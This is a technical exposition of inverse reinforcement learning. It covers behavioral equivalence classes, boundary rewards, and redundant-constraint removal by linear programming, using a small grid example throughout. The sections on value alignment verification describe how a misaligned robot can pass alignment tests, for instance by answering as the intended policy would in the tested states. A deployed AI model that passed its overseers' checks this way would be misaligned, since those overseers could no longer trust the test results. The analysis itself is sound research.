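*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* requires rewards to be non-negative and sum to 1. This keeps everything linear and excludes the zero reward, but still allows the reward that is equal for all states and actions. Amin and Singh shift and scale each non-constant reward so that its smallest value is 0 and its largest is 1, which turns (1, 2, 3, 4) into (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1).

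Both conventions assume that adding a constant to every reward doesn't change which policies are optimal. Rescaling the grid's true weights (−1, −4) in Amin and Singh's way gives (1, 0). These weights express the same preference if the process never ends, but if it ends at cell 0, an agent with weights (1, 0) stays on white cells forever instead of going home. No non-negative weights that sum to 1 are consistent with the grid policy, because BEC(π) requires both weights to be zero or less.

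Kamoutsi and colleagues normalize the penalties instead. In a finite problem, their condition amounts to

Σ_s Σ_a A(s, a) = 1.

The condition is meant to exclude constant costs, but it also excludes every other member of L, because all the penalties of such a reward are zero. It is linear, so the remaining set is still convex. The condition doesn't determine V, since adding a potential-based term doesn't change the penalties. To get a single reward, a learner would have to fix V separately, for instance with the perpendicular part from *Calculus on MDPs*, and also choose how to divide the total penalty among the rejected actions.

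### Tied actions

A tie is a state in which two or more actions are optimal. If a teacher shows both a and b in the same state, the learner obtains

n·w ≥ 0 and −n·w ≥ 0, with n = μ(s, a) − μ(s, b),

and therefore n·w = 0. If n isn't zero, the weights must lie on a plane through the origin, and the cone loses a dimension.

If an agent in the grid sometimes goes down from cell 2 and sometimes left, both routes must be equally good, so its weights must lie on the ray that the detour and shortcut cones share, through (−1, −2.539). If the agent always takes the detour, its weights could lie anywhere in a 21.5° wedge, including on that ray, where the shortcut is equally good. Mixing is therefore more informative than a consistent choice, because it determines the exact rate of exchange between white and grey instead of only a limit on it.

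A policy that mixes actions a and b is optimal exactly when the policy that always picks a and the policy that always picks b are both optimal. Its behavioral equivalence class is the intersection of theirs, which is a shared face of the two cones. Sometimes that face is only the origin. For example, an agent that sometimes goes left and sometimes goes up from cell 4 must value white and grey equally. If it also takes the detour from cell 2, it must dislike grey at least 2.539 times as much as white, and only zero weights meet both conditions.

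*Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives a formula for consistent rewards on state-action pairs that accounts for tied actions. The penalty A(s, a) can be positive only for actions that the policy never takes. Each additional action that the policy sometimes takes sets one more penalty to zero and removes one dimension from the policy's class of consistent rewards. If the policy takes every action in every state, every penalty is zero and only the potential-based terms remain.

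With fewer features, a tie does not always rule out any weights. Under the weights (−1, −0.5), an agent in cell 5 can go home through cells 4 and 1 or through cells 2 and 1. Both routes cross the same colors in the same order, so their feature counts are equal and n is zero. The two moves tie under any weights for which the agent then follows these routes, and the learner learns no more from seeing both moves than from seeing one.

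Published definitions of the class also differ in how they treat ties. Brown and Niekum include the equalities in the class because they assume, like Cakmak and Lopes, that a teacher mixes all its optimal actions. Larian and colleagues use only the action that the policy chooses, which gives a larger cone.

### A volume of zero

The volume measure of Cakmak and Lopes fails with such equalities, because its estimate of the learner's uncertainty drops to zero once the learner has seen two tied actions with different feature counts.

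With two features this does little harm, because the remaining ray fixes the weights up to scale. With k features, an equality still leaves up to k − 1 dimensions. Suppose the grid were part of a larger map with red cells of weight w₂, and the teacher had shown both moves from cell 2 but nothing involving red. The demonstrations would imply that w₁ = 2.539w₀ and w₀ ≤ 0, but w₂ could be anything. The measured uncertainty would be zero, although the learner couldn't determine whether to seek out red cells or avoid them.

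Brown and Niekum give an example in which Cakmak and Lopes's algorithm makes this mistake. The agent can start in any cell of a small grid except the terminal one. The algorithm selects a few demonstrations, finds a volume of zero and stops. None of the demonstrations starts in the upper right corner, and they contain no evidence about how red cells compare with grey ones, so the learner cannot determine what to do from that corner.

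At each step the algorithm picks the demonstration that reduces the volume most, and nothing reduces it more than returning to a state it has already shown and taking the other optimal action. It will therefore choose such a demonstration, whenever one is available, over one that shows a new state. Exact ties would be rare if the true weights were arbitrary real numbers, but people tend to choose round and equal ones. Cakmak and Lopes's test tasks include one map with two equally penalized kinds of terrain and another with two equally rewarded goals.

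Brown and Niekum mention that a teacher could avoid the problem by always choosing the same action in a tied state. Their method doesn't need this restriction because it keeps a list of inequalities and checks which ones the demonstrations have covered. An equality is two entries on the list, and the entries about red and grey stay open until a demonstration covers them. The learner could also keep using volume by counting dimensions first. If the equalities have m independent normals, the remaining weights lie in a space of k − m dimensions, and the learner can measure the cone's volume there.

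Larian and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons between trajectories leave a strictly smaller volume of weights than unlimited demonstrations do, but the strict inequality holds only when no two optimal trajectories from the same start have different feature counts. Their set for demonstrations uses every optimal trajectory, so such a tie already reduces its volume to zero, and the volume of the set for comparisons can't be smaller.

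## Whether the rewards in the cone are equivalent

Every reward in BEC(π) makes π optimal, but some also make other policies optimal. An agent that optimizes such a reward may follow one of those other policies, which can be much worse than π under the true reward. Whether two rewards in the cone are interchangeable therefore depends on all of their optimal policies.

### Sharing a policy, alignment and equivalence

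Let OPT(w) be the set of all policies that are optimal from every state under the weights w, including policies that randomize. A policy belongs to OPT(w) if it takes only optimal actions. *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (2024) proves that these policies are exactly the mixtures of the optimal deterministic ones. Given a policy π and reference weights w\*, such as a teacher's true weights, we can define three sets of weights w:

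- BEC(π) contains w if π is in OPT(w). An agent with these weights may do what π does.
- The aligned reward set of w\* contains w if OPT(w) ⊆ OPT(w\*). Whichever optimal policy an agent with these weights picks, that policy is also optimal under w\*.
- The equivalence class of w\* contains w if OPT(w) = OPT(w\*). An agent with these weights has exactly the same optimal policies to pick from.

Having the same optimal policies is an equivalence relation, but sharing an optimal policy and being aligned are not. An equivalence relation has to be symmetric and transitive, so that it sorts rewards into classes that don't overlap. Sharing an optimal policy is not transitive. In the grid, the weights (−1, −4) and (0, −1) share the optimal policy π, which goes home by the detour, and (0, −1) and (1, −4) share the policies that stay on white cells forever, but (−1, −4) and (1, −4) have no optimal policy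 in common. Alignment is not symmetric. The weights (−1, −4) are aligned with (0, −1) because their only optimal policy, π, is also optimal under (0, −1). But (0, −1) is not aligned with (−1, −4), because under (0, −1) it is also optimal never to go home.

The grid has thirteen equivalence classes: the interiors of its six cones, the six rays between them, and the origin. On a ray, the optimal policies of both neighboring cones are optimal, so the ray forms its own class. In general, the classes are the relative interiors of the cones and their faces. The relative interior of a set is the set without its own boundary, which for a ray is only its endpoint. BECs include their boundaries and overlap there, so the name "behavioral equivalence class" is inexact.

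| Reference weights | Optimal policies | Aligned reward set | Equivalence class |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, −4) | π only | interior of the detour cone (21.5°) | the same set |
| (−1, −2.539) | detour, shortcut and their mixtures | interior of the 45° wedge that joins the detour and shortcut cones | the ray through (−1, −2.539) |
| (0, −1) | all that never enter the grey cell or wait in it | interior of a 156.5° wedge, from (−1, −2.539) to (1, 1) | the ray through (0, −1) |
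| (0, 0) | all | all weights | zero only |

If the reference has a single optimal policy, the aligned reward set and the equivalence class are the same, because every reward has at least one optimal policy. If the reference has several optimal policies, the two sets differ, because a reward whose optimal policies are only some of these is aligned but not equivalent.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that a reward that depends on the action has the same optimal policies as a reference reward if and only if, in the coordinates V and A, its penalty A(s, a) is zero for every action that is optimal under the reference and positive for every other action. BEC(π) only requires the penalties on rejected actions to be nonnegative, so it also includes boundary rewards. The same paper proves that an observer can identify the equivalence class if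 the agent shows all its optimal actions in every state, but not in general if the agent leaves some out. For example, an agent that always takes the detour could have the weights (−1, −4) or (−1, −2.539), which belong to different classes.

Equivalent rewards can rank non-optimal policies differently. For example, π is the only optimal policy under both (−1, −4) and (−1, −100). From cell 2, waiting forever returns −10 under both rewards. The shortcut returns −5.41 under (−1, −4), which is better than waiting, but −91.81 under (−1, −100), which is worse. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that such pairs of rewards exist in every environment except those with one state and two actions. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives a geometric condition for two rewards to rank all policies the same way: their projections onto the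 directions in which occupancy measures can vary must point the same way. In the grid, only positive multiples of (−1, −4) rank all policies as (−1, −4) does.

The ranking matters when an agent doesn't reach an optimal policy. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) notes that training on two rewards with the same optimal policies can produce different learned policies. For instance, reward shaping doesn't change the optimal policies, but it often changes which policy an agent has learned after a fixed number of steps.

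### What a boundary reward can cost

Brown and Niekum state as their Proposition 1 that any weights in BEC(π\*) cause zero loss, provided that the reward is not constant across states. Here π\* is the teacher's optimal policy. The loss of learned weights ŵ is

w\*·(μ_π\* − μ_π̂),

the difference between the returns of π\* and of "the optimal policy" π̂ under ŵ, both measured with the true weights. According to Brown and Niekum, the proposition follows directly from the definition of the class. That would be right if every reward had one optimal policy. But the definition only puts π\* among the optimal policies for ŵ, and π̂ may be a different one.

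Both edges of the detour cone contain non-constant rewards that are counterexamples. Let the true weights be (−1, −4), and suppose a learner settles on (0, −1). White cells then have zero reward, so waiting forever in cell 3 is as good as going home. Under the true weights, waiting returns −1/(1 − 0.9) = −10 and going home returns −1.9, so the loss from waiting is 8.1. If the learner settles on (−1, −2.539) instead, the detour and the shortcut tie, and an agent may cross the grey cell from cell 2, for a loss of 1.3149 under the true weights.

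Brown and Niekum's assumption that an agent mixes its optimal actions evenly reduces the losses but doesn't remove them. With (−1, −2.539), the agent crosses the grey cell half the time and loses 0.66 on average. With (0, −1), it wanders over the white cells until it happens to reach cell 0. If D(s) is its expected white count from cell s, then D(0) = 1 and

D(2) = 1 + 0.9 · [D(5) + 2D(2)]/3
D(3) = 1 + 0.9 · [D(0) + D(4) + 2D(3)]/4
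D(4) = 1 + 0.9 · [D(3) + D(4) + D(5)]/3
D(5) = 1 + 0.9 · [D(2) + D(4) + 2D(5)]/4.

The solution has D(3) = 5.19, compared with 1.9 for going straight home, so the loss from cell 3 is still 3.29.

These cases matter because learners usually optimize an objective, and linear programs return solutions at corners of the feasible region. Weights drawn at random from the cone would almost never fall on its boundary, which has no area. In the grid, Ng and Russell's program returned (−0.394, −1), a multiple of (−1, −2.539), and the method that maximizes the gap to a baseline policy returned (0, −1). These are the two rewards that cause the losses above.

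Weights just inside the boundary are safe only for an agent that optimizes perfectly. Under (−0.001, −1), π is the only optimal policy, but waiting forever in cell 3 returns only 0.0081 less. A training run that stops within 0.01 of the best return could settle on waiting and lose 8.1 under the true weights. This is a reason to prefer a reward some distance from the boundary, and *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) looks for rewards with such a margin. It also finds that randomized target policies offer no advantage, because if the region of rewards that make a randomized policy optimal contains a reward with a given margin, so do the regions for the deterministic policies it mixes.

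### A version of the proposition that holds

The proposition becomes true if the learned weights lie in the relative interior of the cone. Suppose π is optimal under the true weights w\*, and w is in the relative interior of BEC(π). Then every policy optimal under w is also optimal under w\*.

If w = w\*, there is nothing to prove. Otherwise, start at w and move a short distance directly away from w\*. Because w is not on the relative boundary, this leads to another point u that is still in the cone. So w lies between w\* and u:

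w = λw\* + (1 − λ)u, with 0 < λ < 1.

The value of any policy under w is then the same weighted average of its values under w\* and u. Let ρ be a policy optimal under w. Since π is optimal under both w\* and u, ρ can't do better than π under either. If ρ did worse than π under w\* from some state, it would also do worse than π under w from that state, which contradicts ρ being optimal under w. So ρ is optimal under w\*.

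The learned weights need to be in the relative interior of the cone, but the true weights can be anywhere in it. If an agent's true weights are (0, −1) and a learner chooses (−1, −4), the loss is zero. If the weights are swapped, the loss can be 8.1.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* contains a closely related result about the polytope of occupancy measures. If a reward makes the expert optimal, the optimal occupancy measures form a face of the polytope that contains the expert's occupancy measure. If the reward is also in the relative interior of the feasible set, they form the smallest such face. For an expert at a corner, the smallest face is that corner, so optimizing such a reward recovers the expert's occupancy measure. For an expert who sometimes takes the detour from cell 2 and sometimes the shortcut, the smallest face is the edge between those two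 policies, so optimizing the reward can produce any mixture of the two, not necessarily in the expert's proportions.

That result covers rewards with a separate entry for each state and action. With fewer features, policies with the same expected feature counts also tie, but these ties are harmless because the policies have equal values under all weights. The result assumes a fixed distribution of starting states, so it doesn't cover behavior in states the expert never visits.

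### Verifying alignment with strict inequalities

Brown and colleagues recognize the problem with boundary rewards in their 2021 paper on value alignment verification. They study how a person could test a robot, as in a driving test, to find out whether its behavior is optimal by the person's standards. The person has weights w\* and the robot has weights w′. The robot is rational, meaning it takes only actions that are optimal under w′. Since the robot could follow any of its optimal policies, the tester must know that w′ is in the aligned reward set of w\* to be sure that the robot's behavior is optimal under w\*.

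Brown and colleagues point out that being in the cone is not enough. Their examples are the zero reward, the reward that gives white cells zero, and boundary rewards more generally, under which some optimal policies may not be optimal for the person. Their remedy is to make the inequalities strict. For each state s, each action a that is optimal under w\*, and each action b that is not, the robot's weights must satisfy

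w′·(μ(s, a) − μ(s, b)) > 0,

where the counts μ come from an optimal policy of the person. In the grid, this amounts to w₀ < 0 and w₁ < 2.539w₀. The weights (−1, −3) pass, but (0, −1) and (−1, −2.539) do not. None of the normals can be zero, because each has a positive product with the person's own weights.

The tester computes the normals once and can then check any number of robots with one matrix multiplication each. Computing an optimal policy for each robot's weights and evaluating it under w\* would instead require solving a new planning problem for each robot. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) cites this work as the formalization of checking a robot's values with few questions, but it replaces the single true reward with a population of requirements that a model should meet.

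Brown and colleagues state in Lemma 1 that any weights that pass the strict test are in the aligned reward set. This is correct when each state has one optimal action under w\*. The test then ensures that every deviation from the person's policy is strictly worse under w′, so the person's policy is the robot's only optimal one. The lemma also holds if tied actions always have the same expected feature counts, because they then tie for the robot too.

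### How ties break the test

A misaligned robot can pass when tied actions have different counts. This happens in the two-step problem used earlier for partial demonstrations. In state x, action a earns w₁ and action b leads to state y, where the choices are c₁, which earns w₂, and c₂, which earns w₃.

Let the person's weights be (2, 1, 1). In x, action a earns 2 and b leads to a discounted reward of 0.9, so a is optimal. In y, the two actions tie, and the person's policy picks each half the time. The only suboptimal action anywhere is b in x, so the strict test consists of one inequality:

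w₁ > 0.9 · (w₂ + w₃)/2.

A robot with weights (2, 0, 3) passes, since 2 is greater than 1.35. But this robot would choose b and then c₂, for a discounted reward of 2.7. By the person's standards that is worth 0.9 instead of 2, a loss of 1.1. (The example uses rewards that depend on the action, which Brown and colleagues say their results also cover.)

The proof goes wrong where it concludes that the person's policy is optimal under w′. It applies the policy improvement theorem on the grounds that the actions the policy doesn't take are strictly worse than those it takes. But the theorem also requires the actions the policy takes to be equally good under w′, and the test never compares them with each other. In y, both actions are optimal for the person, so the test contains no inequality for that state, even though the robot prefers c₂ by a wide margin. The test computes the value of b as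 if the robot would then mix c₁ and c₂ evenly, which gives 1.35 instead of 2.7.

The problem remains if the person's policy is deterministic. If the policy picks c₁ in y, the test becomes w₁ > 0.9w₂, and (2, 0, 3) passes by a wider margin than before. If it picks c₂, the test becomes w₁ > 0.9w₃. Then (2, 0, 3) fails, but (2, 3, 0) passes, and a robot with those weights also chooses b.

What does work is to impose the strict inequalities for every deterministic policy that is optimal under w\*. In the example, w′ must then satisfy both w₁ > 0.9w₂ and w₁ > 0.9w₃. The general proof has three steps:

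1. Forbid the robot all actions that are suboptimal under w\*, and let d be a deterministic policy that is optimal for the robot among those that remain. Since d uses only actions that are optimal for the person, it is one of the policies for which the test imposes inequalities.
2. Now allow all actions again. Deviating from d to another action that is optimal for the person can't help the robot, because d is already the best policy that uses such actions. Deviating to any other action makes the robot strictly worse off, by the test's inequalities for d. So d is optimal under w′ with all actions allowed.
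3. The Q-values of d are therefore the robot's optimal Q-values, and every action that is suboptimal for the person is strictly suboptimal for the robot. Any optimal policy of the robot avoids them all and so is optimal under w\*.

This repair can require a lot of computation because there may be many optimal policies. With two tied actions in each of 20 states, there are 2²⁰, or about a million, deterministic optimal policies. A tester who knows w′ can instead follow the steps of the proof by solving the restricted planning problem, finding d, and checking the strict inequalities for d alone. This tests alignment exactly, but it requires solving a separate planning problem for each robot, which the strict test was meant to avoid.

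Brown and colleagues used random rewards in their accuracy experiments on grids. Random weights almost never produce ties between actions with different feature counts, so the perfect accuracy they report there isn't evidence about rewards that do produce such ties.

### Why the aligned set need not be convex

The repaired test never passes a misaligned robot, but it can fail an aligned one. Consider a single choice among three actions, where action i earns wᵢ, and let the person's weights be (1, 1, 0). A robot is aligned if it never picks action 3, which means that

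max(w₁, w₂) > w₃.

The weights (2, −4, 0) and (−4, 2, 0) both satisfy this. A robot with the first picks action 1, a robot with the second picks action 2, and the person is equally happy with either action. But a robot with the midpoint of these weights, (−1, −1, 0), picks action 3.

The aligned set here is all weights outside the BEC of action 3. It isn't convex, so no list of linear inequalities can describe it exactly. With or without the repair, the strict test requires w₁ > w₃ and w₂ > w₃, so it rejects both (2, −4, 0) and (−4, 2, 0). In general, the aligned reward set is the union of the relative interiors of BEC(π) over all policies π that are optimal under w\*. This union is convex for all four references in the table above, but it isn't always convex.

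Brown and colleagues claim only that their strict test is sufficient for alignment, so these rejections don't contradict them. They also describe membership in the cone of the person's optimal policy as a necessary condition, which is true only when there are no ties. If the person's weights are (−1, −2.539), the person considers the shortcut and the detour equally good. A robot with weights (−1, −2) is then aligned, because its only optimal policy takes the shortcut, but its weights are not in the BEC of the detour policy.

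### Questions a tester can ask

The strict test uses the robot's weights, but Brown and colleagues show that a tester can do it with less information. If the robot reports its reward in individual states, the tester needs at most as many answers as there are features. In the grid, the rewards of one white cell and the grey cell are enough. If the robot reports only values, the tester can recover a reward by subtracting the discounted value of the next state from the Q-value. For example, Q(3, up) = −1.9 and V(0) = −1 give a reward of −1.9 + 0.9 = −1 in cell 3, and Q(1, left) = −4.9 gives −4.9 + 0.9 = −4 in the grey cell. Both methods assume that the robot answers truthfully.

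The tester can also ask which of two trajectories the robot prefers, since each answer gives the sign of one product n·w′. Two questions are enough for the grid. If the robot would rather go straight home from cell 3 than bump into the edge first, then w₀ < 0. If it prefers the detour to the shortcut when starting from cell 2, then w₁ < 2.539w₀.

Brown and colleagues found that two questions also suffice in a larger grid, where a robot must reach a goal on an island without falling into the water. The reward is 50 for the goal, −1 for each ordinary cell and −50 for each water cell. One question checks that the robot would rather finish than visit more ordinary cells, and the other checks that it prefers ordinary cells to water.

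A robot that reveals only its actions is harder to test. Brown and colleagues prove that no finite number of observed actions can establish exact alignment, because a robot that randomizes may happen to choose correctly each time. If a robot takes the shortcut from cell 2 only 1% of the time, for instance, it has a 37% chance of never taking it in 100 trials. They therefore use heuristics that can pass misaligned robots.

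In one heuristic, the tester asks for the robot's action only in the states that produce the essential inequalities. Twelve of the grid's inequalities reduce to w₀ ≤ 0, so the tester keeps one of them and could ask about any of the cells 1 to 5. Suppose the tester asks about cells 2 and 4. A robot with weights (1, −1) gets the most reward by staying on white cells forever, but it can still answer "down" and "left", as π would, and so pass the test even though it never goes home.

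In experiments on random grids, this heuristic needed few questions but passed more misaligned robots than a second one, which tests the robot at each state along the demonstrations that Brown and Niekum's teaching algorithm selects. The second heuristic was almost perfectly accurate but needed more questions. A third tests the robot at all "critical" states, where the best action is much better than the average one. It needed still more questions, and their number grew with the size of the grid even when the number of features stayed the same.

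### Tests built from a person's preferences

Most people can't write down their weights, so Brown and colleagues build a test from a person's answers. An algorithm asks the person to compare pairs of trajectories and estimates the person's weights from the replies. It discards the pairs whose estimated returns differ by less than a tolerance ε, removes redundant questions, and asks the robot the rest.

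The experimenters tried this in a driving simulator, with a simulated person whose weights they knew. The best tests classified every candidate reward correctly, and one of them kept only six of the 100 questions the algorithm had asked. Answers from the simulated person after the first 50 brought little further improvement.

The perfect score is less impressive because the best tests were selected from about 2,000. Brown and colleagues tried 51 values of ε and four different numbers of answers, with ten repetitions of each combination. They also counted a reward as aligned if it agreed with the true one on all the questions from a long run of the same algorithm (at least 1,000, minus those below the tolerance). The answers to the six questions therefore predicted the answers to a much longer questionnaire. Brown and colleagues did not check whether the optimal policies under each reward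 were also optimal under the true one.

Questions of this kind can also be too strict, because many compare two suboptimal trajectories. A question in the grid might compare taking the shortcut from cell 2 with waiting there forever. A person with weights (−1, −4) prefers the shortcut. A robot with weights (−1, −100) prefers to wait, so it would fail even though it has the same optimal policy as the person. When Brown and colleagues generated additional questions at random from the estimated weights, almost no reward passed.

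They also ran a pilot study in which they answered the questions themselves. They counted a candidate reward as aligned if an optimal trajectory for it looked like reasonable driving. They call this "unjustified" because it ignores the behavior the reward would lead to in situations that a sensible driver rarely reaches. They tried to balance the set between aligned and misaligned candidates, and accuracy peaked at 72% with the tolerance ε near 1. Smaller tolerances failed too many aligned rewards, and larger ones removed so many questions that misaligned rewards passed.

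## Redundant constraints and their removal by linear programming

A constraint is redundant if every weight vector that satisfies the remaining constraints also satisfies it, so dropping it leaves the cone unchanged. In the grid, the inequalities w₀ ≤ 0 and w₁ ≤ 2.539w₀ allow the same weights as the full list of fifteen, so the other thirteen are redundant. A teacher who knows which constraints are needed can choose demonstrations that supply those and ignore the rest.

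### Farkas' lemma

Let n₁, …, n_m be the normals of the other constraints. Farkas' lemma states that n·w ≥ 0 follows from them exactly when

n = λ₁n₁ + … + λ_m n_m for some numbers λ_j ≥ 0.

If n has this form, then n·w = Σ λ_j (n_j·w). Every term is non-negative when w satisfies the other constraints, so n·w ≥ 0, which proves one direction of the claim.

For the converse, let K be the set of all non-negative combinations of n₁, …, n_m, which is a closed convex cone. Suppose n is not in K, let p be the point of K closest to n, and let w = p − n. Because p is the closest point of a convex cone, w is orthogonal to p and has a non-negative dot product with every vector in K. So w satisfies all the other constraints. But n·w = (p − w)·w = −|w|², which is negative, so w violates n·w ≥ 0 and the constraint is not redundant.

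The grid's fifteen normals have four directions, and two of these are combinations of the other two:

(1, −1) = (2.539, −1) + 1.539 · (−1, 0)
(0.1, −1) = (2.539, −1) + 2.439 · (−1, 0).

The first equation means that if white is not rewarding, and grey is at least 2.539 times as bad as white, then grey is at least as bad as white. Removing the redundant constraints leaves (−1, 0) and (2.539, −1), the two constraints that Brown and Niekum also report for this grid.

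Neither constraint is redundant. In the proof's construction for (2.539, −1), the closest combination of the other three normals is (1.77, −1.77), and subtracting (2.539, −1) from it gives w = (−0.77, −0.77). This is a multiple of (−1, −1), which fails only the comparison between the detour and the shortcut.

With two features, a cone that has an interior never needs more than two constraints, however large the grid. With three or more features there is no such limit, since even a three-dimensional cone can have any number of sides. (At the other extreme, if every state-action pair has its own reward, no constraint is redundant, because each one limits a different penalty A(s, a).)

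Pruning also doesn't change which weights satisfy the strict inequalities that Brown and colleagues use to verify alignment. If a non-zero normal n equals Σ λ_j n_j, where the n_j are the other normals and every λ_j ≥ 0, then at least one λ_j is positive, so n·w > 0 whenever every n_j·w > 0.

### The test

Farkas' lemma doesn't say how to find the λ's, but a linear program can. The whole procedure has four steps:

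1. Compute the normal for each state and rejected action, and drop the normals that are zero.
2. Scale the rest to length 1 and merge duplicates.
3. For each normal n_i on the list, minimize n_i·w subject to n_j·w ≥ 0 for every other n_j still on the list, and n_i·w ≥ −1.
4. If the minimum is 0, delete n_i before testing the next normal. If it is −1, keep n_i.

The program searches for weights that violate constraint i but satisfy every other constraint. If no such weights exist, the minimum of n_i·w is 0, attained at w = 0. If such weights exist, scaling them makes n_i·w equal to −1.

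The bound n_i·w ≥ −1 is necessary because the constraints form a cone. Without it, any violating w could be doubled to double the violation, so the program would have no minimum. Brown and Niekum describe a test without the bound, which removes the constraint, optimizes its left-hand side, and checks whether the optimum still respects the limit. On a cone, a solver would then report "unbounded" for every constraint that is needed, which is usable only if the code handles it as a valid result and not as a failed run. Balcan, Seiler and Sharma (2022), in *Output-sensitive ERM-based techniques for data-driven algorithm design*, avoid this problem by putting the tested constraint back into the program with its limit relaxed by 1. For a cone, this is the bound in step 3.

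Bounding the weights instead, say to |w_i| ≤ 1, would also keep the program finite. But the minimum could then be any negative number, including one very close to 0, whereas here it can take only two values.

Consider the grid's four directions. Scaling doesn't affect whether the minimum is 0 or −1, so the simpler unscaled numbers will do. For (1, −1), the program is

minimize w₀ − w₁
subject to −w₀ ≥ 0, 0.1w₀ − w₁ ≥ 0, 2.539w₀ − w₁ ≥ 0 and w₀ − w₁ ≥ −1.

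The objective equals (2.539w₀ − w₁) + 1.539(−w₀), and the constraints keep both terms non-negative. The minimum is therefore 0, so (1, −1) is redundant and can be removed. The multipliers 1 and 1.539 solve the dual program. Most solvers return them along with the minimum, so anyone can check the result by confirming that (2.539, −1) + 1.539(−1, 0) = (1, −1).

For (2.539, −1), the program is

minimize 2.539w₀ − w₁
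subject to −w₀ ≥ 0, 0.1w₀ − w₁ ≥ 0 and 2.539w₀ − w₁ ≥ −1.

The weights (−0.65, −0.65) satisfy the first two constraints and lower the objective to −1, so the normal stays. The same test removes (0.1, −1) and keeps (−1, 0), whose constraint the weights (1, −1) violate.

One pass through the list is enough. If n_i was needed when it was tested, some weights violated it but satisfied every other constraint on the list. Later deletions only shorten the list, so those weights still satisfy every other remaining constraint, and n_i is still needed.

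### Cost and faster methods

A policy that picks one action in each cell of a nine-by-nine grid with four actions gives at most 81 × 3 = 243 inequalities. Removing the redundant ones takes at most 243 linear programs, each with one variable per feature, which is little computation for eight features.

Running time matters more with tens of thousands of constraints, because every program contains almost the whole list. Clarkson's 1994 algorithm keeps the programs small by including only a short list of constraints it has already found to be necessary. It starts from a point z strictly inside the cone. To test a normal n, it solves the program with the short list alone. If the minimum is 0, n is redundant. Otherwise the solver returns weights x that violate n, and the algorithm moves in a straight line from z towards x. The first boundary it reaches belongs to a necessary constraint, so the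 algorithm adds that constraint to the short list and tests n again.

In the grid, suppose the true weights are z = (−1, −4) and we test the constraint (1, −1) with an empty short list. The solver might return the point x = (−1, 0). Moving from z to x raises the grey weight and keeps the white weight at −1. This line first crosses the boundary of (2.539, −1), at a grey weight of −2.539, then those of (1, −1) at −1 and (0.1, −1) at −0.1, so (2.539, −1) goes on the short list. A second program adds the constraint (−1, 0) in the same way, and a third shows that (1, −1) is redundant given those two. Each program either discards a constraint or finds a needed one, so the number of programs is still at most the number of constraints.

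A teacher's own weights can serve as z if they satisfy every constraint strictly. Balcan and colleagues also use the boundary crossings to find neighboring regions. They study algorithms with adjustable parameters, such as gap penalties in DNA sequence alignment, and divide the parameter space into regions within which the algorithm's output stays the same. Each needed constraint separates a region from a neighbor, so pruning one region's constraints also identifies the regions to explore next. In the grid, crossing the boundary of (2.539, −1) leads from the detour cone to the shortcut cone, while the line w₁ = w₀ touches the detour cone only at the origin.

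Avis and Jordan (2025), in *Parallel Redundancy Removal in lrslib with Application to Projections*, timed the two approaches. On a six-variable problem with 40,000 inequalities, of which 261 were needed, Clarkson's algorithm took 83 seconds and the classical test took 2,814. Even on 160 processor cores, the classical test took 145 seconds. On a problem with almost no redundant inequalities, the times were closer, at 165 and 203 seconds.

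Avis and Jordan also point out that the line may reach several boundaries at the same point, and the algorithm may then keep a redundant constraint. Clarkson's paper doesn't mention this difficulty. It can easily happen with a cone, because all the boundaries meet at the origin. If the solver in the example had returned (1/3, 4/3), which violates (1, −1) by just as much, the line from (−1, −4) would have passed through the origin. Starting from a slightly different z would avoid the coincidence.

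*Combinatorial Redundancy Detection* (2014), by Fukuda, Gärtner and Szedlák, presents a method that needs less information from each linear program, but it is generally slower than Clarkson's algorithm and its running time grows exponentially with the number of variables. *Canonical representations of polyhedra* shows that removing redundancy is as hard as linear programming, up to a polynomial factor, so there is no realistic hope of avoiding linear programming altogether.

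Brown and Niekum cite Paulraj and Sumathi (2010), *A Comparative Study of Redundant Constraints Identification Methods in Linear Programming Problems*, for the linear programming test. That study compares the test with four methods that need less computation and recommends a heuristic, partly because it flags more constraints as redundant. This is a strange reason to prefer the heuristic, because the linear program detects every redundant constraint, so a method that flags more must be flagging some that are not redundant. On a test problem with 51 constraints, the linear program flagged 21 as redundant and the heuristic flagged 30.

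Three of the four alternatives are no use for behavioral equivalence classes because every constraint has a zero on one side. The recommended heuristic compares the points where constraints cut the coordinate axes, but planes through the origin all cut them at zero. A method by Stojković and Stanimirović divides by the constant on the right-hand side, which is zero. The bounds method checks the lowest value a constraint can take when each variable is within its limits. If each weight lies between −1 and 1, the lowest value of n·w is minus the sum of the absolute entries of n. This is negative for every non-zero normal, so the method never finds a redundant constraint. The fourth alternative, Telgen's method, uses the tables of the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs, so it is closer to the exact test than to a shortcut.

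### Duplicates and rounding

Step 4 deletes each redundant constraint before testing the next one, because waiting until the end to delete them can remove constraints that are needed. Suppose a program doesn't merge duplicates and tests all fifteen of the grid's inequalities against the full list before deleting any. Each of the twelve copies of w₀ ≤ 0 is implied by the other eleven, so the program deletes all twelve and keeps only w₁ ≤ 2.539w₀. The cone then grows from 21.5° to a half-plane, which includes the weights (1, −1), under which an agent stays on white cells forever.

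Avis and Jordan ran into this problem when they divided the tests among many processors, because no processor had a record of the others' deletions. Constraints that are strictly slack everywhere, such as x ≤ 5 when x ≤ 3 is also on the list, can be deleted safely. Only redundant constraints that the feasible set touches can depend on each other in this way. In a cone, the feasible set touches every redundant constraint, because w = 0 satisfies them all with equality.

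Merging duplicates first solves the problem if the computer can recognize them. Because of rounding errors, two copies of a normal may differ in the last digit, so Brown and colleagues merge normals whose cosine distance (one minus the cosine of the angle between them) is below 0.0001. This tolerance corresponds to an angle of about 0.8°. Around the normal (2.539, −1), every constraint w₁ ≤ c·w₀ with c between roughly 2.44 and 2.65 counts as a duplicate. If a list contained both w₁ ≤ 2.6w₀ and w₁ ≤ 2.539w₀, the code would keep one of them arbitrarily. If it kept the looser one, a learner could settle on (−1, −2.57), which the true cone excludes. A much smaller tolerance leaves copies of the same constraint on the list.

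Rounding can also turn a zero row into a false constraint. In the non-terminating version of the grid, twelve of the fifteen normals are differences between (10, 0) and (10, 0). If the computed difference is (10⁻¹⁵, 0) instead of zero, scaling it to length 1 gives (1, 0), which wrongly forbids negative white rewards. The check for zero rows must therefore come before the scaling and use its own tolerance.

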